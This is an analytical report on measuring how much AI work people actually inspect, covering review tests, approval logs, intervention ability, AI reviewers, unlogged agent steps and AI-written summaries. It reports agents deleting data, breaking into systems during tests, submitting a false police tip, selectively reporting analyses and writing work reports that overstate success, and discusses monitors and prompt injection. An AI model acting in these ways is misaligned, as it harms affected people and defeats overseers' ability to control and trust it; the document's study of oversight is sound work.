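The main difficulty is finding out what decided the outcome. Suppose a recruiter opens 100 low-scoring applications and rejects 99. She may have followed the score without thinking, or she may have read every application and found that the score was usually right. Her rate of agreement with the score is the same either way. An employer could learn more by giving recruiters a random sample of applications without scores and checking how many of the low scorers they keep. If they keep 20 in 100 without the score but only one in 100 with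 it, the score is probably deciding many of the outcomes.

Fixed rules are another difficult case. Some employers begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. The ICO says that the result isn't a decision, because the system applies a fixed rule without evaluating anyone. Yet failing such a question settles the applicant's outcome as firmly as a low score does. In the example, if another 200 people had failed one, 1,200 people would have had their outcomes settled, and a person would have read about 8% of their applications. It seems reasonable to leave the 200 out of a figure about AI work, because a fixed rule involves no AI, but the employer should state how many there were. A score threshold is different because the system's evaluation determines who falls below the cut-off, even if a person chose it.

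### Alerts that never come

A person can get an outcome without anyone recording a decision about them. Suppose the hiring system only ranks the 1,000 applicants, and the recruiter reads from the top until she has filled the jobs. If she stops before reaching the applicant in 400th place, he doesn't get a job, but a log of rejections would have no entry for him. Counting outcomes instead of recorded decisions has the advantage of including him, because every applicant has an outcome.

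Cases in which a system raises no alert are harder to count. Suppose a hospital program checks 2,000 patients for signs that their condition is getting worse. It raises alerts for 40, and nurses respond to all of them. Coverage is 100% of alerts but 2% of patients. Whether the other 1,960 belong in the denominator depends on what the staff do when there is no alert. If nurses examine every patient anyway, the absence of an alert has very little effect on care. If the hospital has cut back its rounds because it trusts the program, a patient without an alert may not be examined.

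The number of checks that end without an alert also depends on how often the program runs. If it checks every patient once a minute, it makes 2.88 million checks a day, almost all of which end without an alert. Running it every two minutes would halve the number of checks without changing anyone's care. A better unit is one patient for one day, because that count stays the same however often the program runs.

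The settled-outcome unit works least well for people who never enter a process. New York's law does not cover a tool that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply, because DCWP counts someone as a candidate only after they apply for a specific position. A person the tool passes over has no application to count and may never learn the job existed. An employer could count the résumés the tool searched, but it would be a stretch to say the search settled an outcome for each person.

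### Small decisions that add up

The opposite problem arises when a system makes many decisions about the same person and each has little effect alone. In an example from the ICO, an algorithm sets a factory worker's pay rate for each shift based on predictions of the worker's productivity. Suppose it cuts the worker's pay by £2 on each of 220 shifts in a year, or £440 in total. A payroll clerk who checks 22 shifts has reviewed 10% of the decisions and may find every deduction too small to question. A colleague who checks only the yearly total sees the £440 loss but has reviewed none of the individual decisions.

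The better unit here is one worker over a fixed period, such as a year. The review has to cover the total for that period, not just one shift. The employer should choose the period before it sees the results, because a short enough period would make any loss look trivial.

A company can miss harm that builds up over many decisions if it applies a legal threshold of significance to each decision separately. The ICO treats an ordinary video recommendation as an automated decision that usually has no significant effect. But it says an online game that profiles children and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing is likely to have a significant effect. A single offer might keep a child playing for only a few more minutes. If the company tested each offer separately, it could find that none was significant and report a denominator of zero.

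If an organisation can't confidently tell which people a type of decision will significantly affect, the ICO advises it to apply the legal safeguards to all decisions of that type. The same approach would work for coverage figures. A company would leave decisions out of the denominator only if it could show that they were trivial even when added together.

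## What has to happen for a unit to count as inspected

Whatever the unit, someone has to decide what a reviewer must do before it counts in the numerator. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the work and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing outputs for errors. Software can record acts, such as opening a file or clicking a button, but not whether the reviewer understood the work, so most coverage figures are based on acts.

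### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

Suppose the clerks also rewrote four of the housing association's 200 logged letters from scratch to see whether they would write the same letters.

| Test | Letters that met it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The log held a copy that a clerk could open | 200 | 100% |
| A clerk opened it | 180 | 90% |
| A clerk read it to the end | 120 | 60% |
| A clerk checked it against the tenant's file | 30 | 15% |
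| A clerk redid the work and compared the results | 4 | 2% |

Availability is the weakest test because nobody has to do anything. Any office that keeps complete logs will score 100%.

Opened units are easy to count, since most software records when a reviewer opens one, but the count is only an upper limit on how many were read. Timing can lower that limit, because someone who had a 770-line pull request open for 20 seconds did not read it. Having it open for an hour is little evidence that they did, because they may have been away from the screen.

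A reading test must specify what the person has to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh) describes a trial of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The answer is two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages to reach it, and their 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A company could say a person had read the AI's work whether they read only the two names or the whole log.

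Checking needs the same precision, because checking only the result can miss an error in the method. Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its figures fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists first thought the run had succeeded. When they looked at the procedure, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speeds and then combined them. The figures were acceptable because that fly happened to be close to the average.

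Redoing the analysis would not necessarily have helped, because a scientist who did it properly but compared only the final numbers would have found that they agreed. The five tests rank a reviewer's effort more reliably than what the reviewer will catch.

Some checks are also too coarse for certain errors. The laboratory's lead researcher looks at a plot of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should move alternately. If they don't, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. But an agent that moves data between two programming languages, one counting from zero and the other from one, can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible. A log entry of "checked" is much more useful if the reviewer also records what they compared with what.

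### What developers look at

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work. It describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits and instructions in advance, planning the task with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. The first two happen before there is any output to inspect, so they can't add to the numerator, even though they may prevent more errors than review does.

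The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and when they did, they mostly skimmed the logs. Review of finished work was much more common but varied widely. One developer said of serious projects, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was content to let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

Many relied on something easier to review than the code:

- **The plan.** Some developers checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it. They had inspected a different document from the one that would go into the product.
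- **Test results.** Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people could guarantee the tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all. This is a check against evidence by someone who may not have read a line.
- **A quick look.** Some skimmed the names of functions, the agent's explanations or its list of changes, which meets the test of opening and only part of the test of reading.
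- **Trust.** In unfamiliar territory, developers tended to defer to the agent. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

If inspecting a unit means reading it, a developer who relies on passing tests instead of reading the code has not inspected it, though they may have better evidence that it works than a developer who read it. A log should therefore record what each reviewer did, because a single grade would hide this difference.

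The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to skip monitoring. The study is good evidence that these habits exist, but not of how common they are.

Kerner reports that in the vendor-sponsored LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of the code without understanding every detail, and another 11% said they were mostly checking that it ran and passed its tests. If each respondent could choose only one answer, at most 31% claimed a fuller understanding. These are shares of respondents and can't be converted into shares of code. Still, a team could truthfully report high coverage if manual review counts as inspection, and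 much lower coverage if inspection requires understanding the code in detail.

### Approval and the ability to intervene

Approving a letter is a separate test from reading it. The clerks approved 180 letters by pressing "send", including 60 that they had not read to the end. A colleague who reads one of those letters in the files a week later has read it without approving it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of its requests for permission, and that they paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. The decline in attention is better evidence of carelessness, but an approval log would not reveal it, because the log records careful and careless approvals the same way.

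The ability to intervene is even weaker evidence that someone read the output. Suppose the housing association's program held every letter for an hour, during which any clerk could stop it. All 200 letters would count as inspected by this standard, including the 20 that nobody opened.

Even so, Anthropic argues in its study of agent autonomy that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and does not require people to approve every action. Its evidence comes from Claude Code, where new users, with about 10 sessions of experience, interrupted Claude in 5% of turns. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. More experienced users interrupted in around 9% of turns, although they also let Claude run without manual approval more often. Anthropic interprets this as beginners approving each step and so seldom needing to interrupt, while experienced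 users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It advises governments against requiring approval of every action, which it expects would add friction without necessarily improving safety.

Anthropic sells agents, which are worth more to customers if they need fewer approvals. But its argument has some force, because attention fell as the number of requests grew. The interruption data are harder to interpret because, as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that those users were following the work. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a person can notice without reading anything.

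The main objection to using this standard in a coverage figure is that a clerk's ability to stop a letter produces no event to count. A company with a stop button could therefore claim 100% coverage indefinitely. Chan and colleagues distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight a company achieves, because cost or negligence can leave the capacity unused. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Passi and Singh add that a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

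Counting interruptions does not show how many turns were inspected, because someone may have closely watched or ignored the 91% of turns that were not interrupted. A change in the interruption rate is also hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop could mean that staff watched less or that Claude needed less correction.

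The best reply is to define the ability to intervene so narrowly that it is true or false of each unit. For an action, a company could require that someone with authority to stop it was on duty, had enough information to judge it, and had time to act before it took effect. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a week and 250 meet all three requirements, the company can report that people were able to stop 25% of the actions.

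A company can also test whether people would have stopped a harmful action when they were able to. Chan and colleagues propose experiments in which a company instructs an AI system to subvert the company's research and measures how often its oversight catches this. If the company planted 20 harmful actions that people could stop, and they stopped eight, it would know that people often fail to stop actions they could have stopped.

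The number of actions a person could have stopped can be counted, but it differs from review coverage. If the person on duty could have stopped 250 actions but looked at only ten, counting all 250 as inspected would include 240 that nobody looked at. A company that relies on intervention should therefore publish both the number of actions someone could have stopped and the number someone looked at.

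### Who looked, when and with what power

A test for inspection also has to fix three conditions.

The first is who reviewed the output. The reviewer may work alone or with AI help, which can range from a tool that highlights suspicious lines to a summary read in place of the work. The Go example suggests also recording whether the reviewer knew the subject. In the LeadDev survey, only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects might reach.

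The second factor is when the person looked. A developer who reviews code after the agent has finished is usually in time, because the code doesn't reach users until someone merges and releases it. But if the agent deleted a database while writing that code, the review comes too late to prevent the deletion. A single review can therefore come before some of a task's effects and after others.

An inspection applies only to the version that was reviewed. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that whenever an agent fixed a problem, they had to review everything again, because the agent might have altered other parts of the code. If a company counts a pull request as reviewed because someone read the first draft, its count may include code that no one has seen.

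The third condition is that the reviewer can change the result. Some reviewers can refuse the work, while others can only comment on it or report a problem. Even a reviewer who can interrupt an agent may not be able to correct it. One developer found that giving an agent the right context after it had gone wrong didn't fix the problem, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Passi and Singh warn that people who supervise agents without adequate means can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they were poorly placed to prevent.

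Chan and colleagues' proposed sampling scheme (the ninth of their 14 metrics) would capture much of this, because it records what kind of human review each output had and how much AI assisted. A company could later use the same records to calculate coverage under several tests.

Chan and colleagues don't set out a standard list of kinds, and they have no separate entries for the reviewer's timing and power. Those would be easy to add. Three entries might look like this:

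| Output | What the reviewer did | Who looked | AI help | Before it took effect? | Could the reviewer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request | Read every changed line | An engineer who had not set the task | None | Yes | Yes |
| Pull request | Opened it and approved it | The person who ran the agent | Highlighted lines | Yes | Yes |
| Data analysis | Read it and checked it against the raw data | A scientist on another team | None | No | No |

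All three outputs had some human review, so the loosest test counts 100% of them as inspected. Only the first meets a stricter test, which requires that a person read the work itself before it took effect and could have stopped it. That seems a reasonable minimum for calling an output "inspected" in a public claim. Later checks like the scientist's are valuable but should be counted separately.

Nobody can observe reading directly, which is the weak point of this minimum. A company could question a sample of reviewers about what they had approved, much as Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits would question people about their own projects.

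The scheme is also meant to allow comparisons of defect rates across kinds of review, but these are hard to make. Unreviewed outputs can appear to have fewer defects because nobody has looked for them. Counting only the defects that emerge after production reduces this bias, but some take a long time to surface, especially in scientific work. Chan and colleagues also point out that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones.

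### Whether AI reviews belong in the numerator

An AI reviewer can open and read every unit, and sometimes check it against evidence. Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on past code and estimated that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, before they reached users.

This is the best case for counting AI reviews. These bugs had got past skilled engineers, so a company that cares about defects has good reason to value a reviewer that finds them. But the tool would have missed about two-thirds of the bugs. Anthropic describes the ones it caught as its engineers' mistakes, so the result is better evidence that Claude can find human errors than that it can find its own.

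That distinction matters because agents often review their own code. In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said this happens at their organisations. Its wording could cover anything from the same session checking itself to a fresh copy of the model with different instructions. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the author will tend to miss the same errors. Zhu and Cai therefore argue that verification should compare the observed result with the goal and its constraints, not just ask the same model whether it succeeded.

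AI review doesn't always replace human review. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29% of LeadDev's respondents reported both that agents review their own code and that people review most or all AI-generated code. 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, but verifying flags doesn't cover the changes that the tool passed. Suppose an AI reviewer reads 100 changes and flags 15. People check those 15 flags and read 30 other changes in full. AI coverage is 100%, and people looked at some part of 45 changes, but they read only 30 in full.

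A human review figure should not count AI reviews in its numerator, however good they are. Readers want to know how much of the work a person has seen, and if AI reviews counted, an AI reviewer that reads everything would keep the figure at 100%. AI reviews should have a separate figure, with a note of which model wrote the work and which reviewed it. A person who uses AI help still counts if they meet the stated test themselves.

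Anthropic's September 2026 metrics on its internal agents show why automated checks and human inspection need separate columns. Anthropic says the metrics measure its ability to oversee and intervene in what its agents do on its systems. Most of the figures that IT之家 summarised count automated checks, such as decisions a monitor blocked and transcripts a second system flagged. Only the figure for transcripts sent to human reviewers, about 50 a week, counts human inspection. If the monitor examined every decision, Anthropic could report 100% coverage by including AI checks in the numerator, and the figure would stay at 100% even if people stopped reading those 50 transcripts.

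## Actions inside a task that no person sees

Most people who review an agent's work look at the output it returns. The actions that produced that output are usually logged, but few people open the log, and some of what happened isn't recorded there. A company has to decide which of these actions, if any, to count in its coverage figure.

### One task with fifty actions

Suppose the housing association's tenants have been getting every rent reminder twice. An IT officer asks an agent to find the cause, fix it and apologise to the affected tenants, and she lets it act without asking her permission each time. After 20 minutes and 50 actions, it returns a short summary, the changed code for her to release, and a copy of the apology.

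| Actions | What the officer sees | What only the logs hold | What may leave no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 searches | A status line for each, if she is watching | The search terms and results | Web pages that have since changed |
| 15 file reads | A status line for each, if she is watching | The names and contents of the files | Which passages shaped the fix |
| 1 handover to a second agent | "Checking which tenants were affected" | The instructions and the list that came back | Why the agent worded the instructions that way |
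| 12 database look-ups by the second agent | Nothing | The queries, in a separate log | Tenants that the queries missed |
| 4 edits to the code | The two that survive in the final version | The two that the agent undid | Why it abandoned them |
| 7 commands | "Tests passed" | Five test runs, a restart of the mail program and the deletion of a queue of unsent messages | What was in the queue |
| 1 message | The text of the apology | The 60 addresses it went to | What the tenants made of it |

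Suppose the queue held 30 reminders that had never been sent, as well as the duplicates. The log records the deletion but not the queue's contents, so the officer first learns of the problem when some of the tenants who didn't get a reminder miss their rent.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions, can include approval checkpoints. If she had asked for a checkpoint before every edit, command and message, she would have faced 12 requests, including the one to delete the queue. But an action marked "approved" in a log was not necessarily approved by a person. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports that many commands pass because they are on a list of permitted commands or run in a sealed-off environment. A classifier (an automatic check that allows or blocks an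 action) reviews only a small share of the agent's actions.

Actions can also be fully logged without anyone knowing what the log contains. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. That incident dated from January, so its record had existed for months before anyone at the company knew what it showed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including the logs of agents working for other agents. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This wider search found no other case as serious.

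Wang and colleagues note that the software that runs agents often keeps no record of the outside effects an agent has already caused. An agent restarted from a saved state after a crash can therefore repeat an action, such as a payment. An agent's visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how it arrived at its actions, so reviewers can't fill all the gaps in the logs by reading it.

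### Work handed to other agents

The main agent's log records the handover as a single action. The second agent's 12 look-ups are in a separate log, so a company that counted only from the main log would find 38 actions instead of 50. If the officer read all 38, she could report 100% coverage when the true figure was 76%. The more work the main agent handed over, the smaller the logged denominator would be.

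Delegation can also create errors that neither log shows clearly. Suppose the fault began last month, but the main agent asked for tenants who had received two reminders this month. The second agent answered correctly, and the main agent wrote to everyone on the list. To notice that some tenants were missing, a reviewer would have to compare the instructions with the officer's original request. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that when separate agents plan, carry out and evaluate work, their exchanges can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output.

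The problem is harder when the second agent belongs to someone else. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations share a set of rules, and open environments with no central authority. If the association's agent had asked a mail company's agent to find the duplicates, the association would probably have only the question and the answer, so it couldn't count or review the steps in between. It could at least report how many times its agent handed work to an outside agent, so that readers would know the denominator was incomplete.

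### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy has two parts. One is the sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' own software, which gave the 73% figure for human involvement. The other covers Claude Code, where the company can follow a whole session.

In the customer sample, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, and about 270,000 had no apparent human involvement. The overlap between these two groups matters more for assessing unseen harm than the size of either group, but the published totals don't show it. A person might have been involved in all of the apparently irreversible calls or in none of them.

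Human involvement falls from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic offers two explanations: approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Either way, people seem to be involved least often in the tasks that are likely to contain the most actions.

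In the Claude Code data, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Automatic approval is measured per session and interruptions per turn, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much work went unwatched. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may simply reflect people changing their settings.

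The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked over twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops bring a person back to the work, but at points the agent chooses. In the rent-reminder task, a question about the wording of the apology would have brought the officer back without drawing her attention to the queue. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

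### What its limits teach about counting

The study's limits would affect almost anyone trying to count human involvement in agents' actions.

Claude's classification errors mostly ran one way, towards finding a human who wasn't there. Let h be the true share of calls with a human involved and f the share of the remaining calls that Claude wrongly labelled as having one. If Claude missed almost nobody, then:

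observed share = h + f × (1 − h)

With an observed share of 73%, h would be 70% if f were 10%, and 64% if f were 25%. These values of f are illustrative, but any false detections make the true share lower than the published one. A company could correct its own figure by having people check a random sample of the calls in each category.

Sampling by call gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose ten agents each make five calls with a person present, and another makes 150 calls alone. People are then involved with 10 of the 11 agents but only 25% of the calls. In Anthropic's data, complex tasks had less human involvement and probably more calls, so a count by task might well have come out above the 73% found by call. A random sample of calls still gives a sound estimate of the share of calls, but not of the share of tasks or customers.

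Joining calls into tasks is also difficult. If 27% of calls have no person present, 27% of tasks may run entirely unattended, or people may attend every task for about three-quarters of its actions. The first pattern might require putting a person in charge of the unattended tasks, and the second might require better checkpoints. Anthropic could not distinguish the two patterns in its customer data. A company that runs its own agents could give each task an identifier and attach it to every call, including calls by any agent that takes over part of the work.

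Human review after the event was invisible too. An agent might draft 500 letters overnight with nobody present, and clerks might read them all in the morning. So the 73% is an upper bound on human presence around the calls, but not on review. Calculating review coverage requires linking the record made while an agent runs to a later record of who read the output.

The sample also mixed real actions with tests. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades its models ordered ever took place, and it believes many apparent thefts of data were security evaluations. Some "irreversible" actions may have had no real effect. A company should label its test runs before counting, although the label doesn't prove that a test is harmless. The four break-ins happened in tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the open internet.

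### Whether checking the result covers the steps

Checking an agent's result without checking the steps it took is sometimes enough. If an agent translating a letter can only read the original and write the translation, a bilingual clerk who compares the two has checked everything that matters. For tasks like the rent reminders, checking only the result relies on several assumptions that may be false.

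The deleted queue is a counterexample to the premise that every effect that matters shows in the result, because the corrected code and the apology would look the same whether or not 30 other reminders had vanished. Recorded runs have also had effects that the result didn't show. In the simulated software company that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent that renamed an account to "Alex Turner" never restored the old name. The run ended with none of the requested work done, so someone checking the result would have seen the failure but not the altered account. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a British government test in which Claude's actions affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, although the task was only to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network.

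An action's effect outside the task can go unnoticed for months. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages for Anthropic. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police didn't know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date confirmed in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found the false tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to officers.

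The form had been in another organisation's records for 81 days. A reviewer who read the model's output might have noticed the submission, since filling in forms could have been one of the example tasks. But checking the quality of the examples would not have shown whether any of them had reached real investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, and reports that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. The impact in Philadelphia was minimal partly because the tip was marked as spam.

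**Discarded attempts can change what a result means.** Suppose an agent has to find out whether text messages reduce late rent, and they actually make no difference. It analyses the data in 20 ways, using different dates, groups of tenants and definitions of "late", and reports only the one analysis with a statistically significant effect. If each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive and the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. An expert who repeated the reported analysis would get the same numbers, and could learn about the other 19 only from the log.

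An agent can create this bias without intending to deceive, by trying things until one works. Deliberate concealment is another risk. In its work on agents that act against instructions, Anthropic lists altered records and hidden code changes among the failures that developers should measure.

A run's final answer doesn't always come from the steps its agents took. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of 58 failed runs (45%) of one multi-agent system ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. All 58 runs were chosen because they failed, so the 45% can't be applied to agents in general, but the finding does show that a finished-looking answer is weak evidence of finished work.

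**A reviewer can see from the result that something went wrong.** Wang and colleagues had a copy of Claude annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the trace held evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person reading the steps might have caught some of these errors earlier, but the figures probably overstate how many, because the annotator knew that every run had failed and was looking for the cause. Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

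The manager's argument also assumes that the officer reviews outputs in time to stop them. She could refuse to release the code, but she read the apology only after 60 tenants had received it.

### The comparison with human workers

Employers don't review their staff's work step by step either. They don't watch an accountant open each file or ask a solicitor to justify every search, and a company that tried would lose most of the benefit of employing them. People also hide failed analyses and leave side effects out of their reports. It would be odd to hold agents to a stricter standard by requiring someone to read every search they make.

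This is a good argument against reading everything, but it doesn't justify looking only at results. Employers already check particular steps when a mistake would be costly or hard to undo. Many require a second signature on large payments, for example, and don't treat correct year-end accounts as proof that every payment was proper.

Employers also rely on workers' judgement, memory and wish to keep their jobs, all of which agents may lack. A clerk practising with online forms would probably realise that a murder inquiry was the wrong place to practise. She would also remember at least some of what she had done and could answer questions about it. Asking an agent afterwards is less dependable because its report of its own work may be wrong or incomplete.

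Scale is another difference. A clerk's bad habit affects only her own cases, while copies of a single model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of tasks on the same day. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents also produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. But agents are easier to supervise than people in one respect, because their software can log every tool call with little effort and a company can sample those logs without having to watch anyone work.

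### Three rules for counting steps

A company could leave steps out of its figure, count them all, or count only those with outside or irreversible effects. Under the third option, the rent-reminder task has three steps to count: restarting the mail program, deleting the queue and sending the apology. The edits don't count because the new code has no effect until the officer releases it.

The table shows each rule applied to two versions of the task. In the first, as before, the officer reads only what the agent returns, including the results of two edits and the message. In the second, she also reads and approves every edit, command and message before it takes effect.

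| Rule | Units in the task | She reads only what the agent hands back | She also approves edits, commands and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore steps | 1 | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Count all steps | 50 | 3 of 50 (6%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Count steps with outside or irreversible effects | 3 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

Ignoring steps takes little effort and suits work like the translation, where the agent can change only its output. Here the result is 100% whether or not the officer had a chance to save the queue. Ignoring steps would also hide the effect of a switch to automatic approval, which many experienced Claude Code users make.

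Counting all steps avoids arguments about which ones matter. But 37 of the 50 are searches, reads and look-ups, so a reviewer could reach 74% coverage without seeing any edits, commands or messages. The denominator also grows whenever an agent retries something, so it partly measures how well the agent works.

The third rule focuses on the steps most likely to do lasting harm, and it is the most practical for large volumes. If a company's agents made 100,000 calls a week and a reviewer needed two minutes for each, reading them all would take over 3,300 hours. If 0.8% were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, reading those would take about 27 hours. Adding reversible actions with outside effects would increase the work, perhaps considerably, but they belong in the count because an action is reversible in practice only while someone who could reverse it knows that it happened. The Philadelphia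 police did not know for 81 days that there was a tip to remove.

The rule's main weakness is that reading can be harmful too. When Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of groups of tool calls from 1 to 10, retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. A rule that counts only changes would leave out the medical records, even though Claude rated them riskier than the bug fixes. Reading can also lead to harm later in the task. Anthropic explains that attackers use "prompt injection" to trick agents into harmful actions, and the trick may be hidden in a page or file that the agent opens.

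The third rule is still the best basis for a figure about agents' actions, but it should also count any access to personal or confidential data. Adding the second agent's 12 look-ups of tenants' records gives the rent-reminder task 15 countable actions. The officer who read only what the agent handed back saw the result of one action (7%), and the officer who approved edits, commands and messages saw three actions (20%). Actions that nobody can classify should stay in the denominator, because excluding obscure commands would improve the score.

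Discarded analyses need a separate count because they usually change nothing outside the agent, so the third rule would not include them. For the study of text messages, the agent's software could report that the agent ran 20 analyses and presented one. A reviewer would then know to open the log before trusting the result.

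## Whether reading an AI-written summary counts as review

Reviewers who can't read a whole log often read a summary instead, usually an AI-written one. In the rent-reminder task, the officer read the agent's short account of 50 actions. If reading such an account counts as reviewing the task, almost any organisation can report coverage near 100%, because agents can attach a summary to everything they do.

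Sometimes a summary is the output, as when a clerk asks for a digest of a tenant's file, and someone who reads that digest has read the AI's work. It is harder to decide how to treat summaries that people read in place of the work.

### Four kinds of summary

The system that did the work usually also writes the summary. Coding agents typically end a task with a report and write the descriptions of their own pull requests. The agent has the fullest record of what happened, but if it misunderstood the task, its summary will probably repeat the misunderstanding.

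A different system can read the log and summarise it. It may catch a mistake that the agent missed, but it can't report anything that isn't in the log, and if it runs on the same model, it may miss the same kinds of mistakes as the agent.

Some summaries link each statement to the record behind it, such as a test result or a changed file. The links make checking quicker for readers who follow them.

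Some summaries condense other summaries. For example, a main agent reports on work it handed to other agents, or an office gives its board a one-page summary of a month of agents' reports. Whoever writes the final summary may never have seen the original work.

The argument that reading an AI-written summary counts as review has three premises: the summary is faithful to the work, it includes whatever would change the reader's mind, and the reader could look further if something seemed wrong. If all three were true, someone who read only the summary would nearly always make the same decision as someone who read everything.

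### Is the summary faithful?

The most reassuring evidence comes from pull requests. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared 23,247 descriptions by five coding agents with the code they described. They scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. Only 406 descriptions (1.7%) scored badly enough to count as a serious mismatch, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

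The researchers tested that score on 600 pull requests they had labelled by hand. It found 55% of the mismatches, and about 74% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches. If the same rates held for the full set, about 301 of the 406 flagged pull requests would be real mismatches, and there would be roughly 550 in total, or 2.4% of pull requests. The correction is rough because the researchers chose the 600 to cover a spread of scores, agents and tasks, not at random, but gross mismatches still seem to be rare.

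*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally fit their code. On one measure of how similar the description and code are in meaning, agents' pull requests averaged 0.94 and human ones 0.93. But such measures mostly capture whether two texts are about the same topic, and one false sentence in a long description would barely change the score. When Gong and colleagues tried a similar measure, only 8% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches.

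Checking individual claims gives a much worse result. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

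The error rate here also depends on the unit counted. The accuracy scores that Yang and colleagues published for an automatic detector imply that about a fifth of individual claims were unfaithful, but a reader who accepted whole reports would have accepted an error 37% of the time. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, and Yang and colleagues don't offer the 37% as an estimate for all such sessions.

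Few of the errors they describe were pure invention. They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the code off and reported "Done." But it had sent the code to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed.

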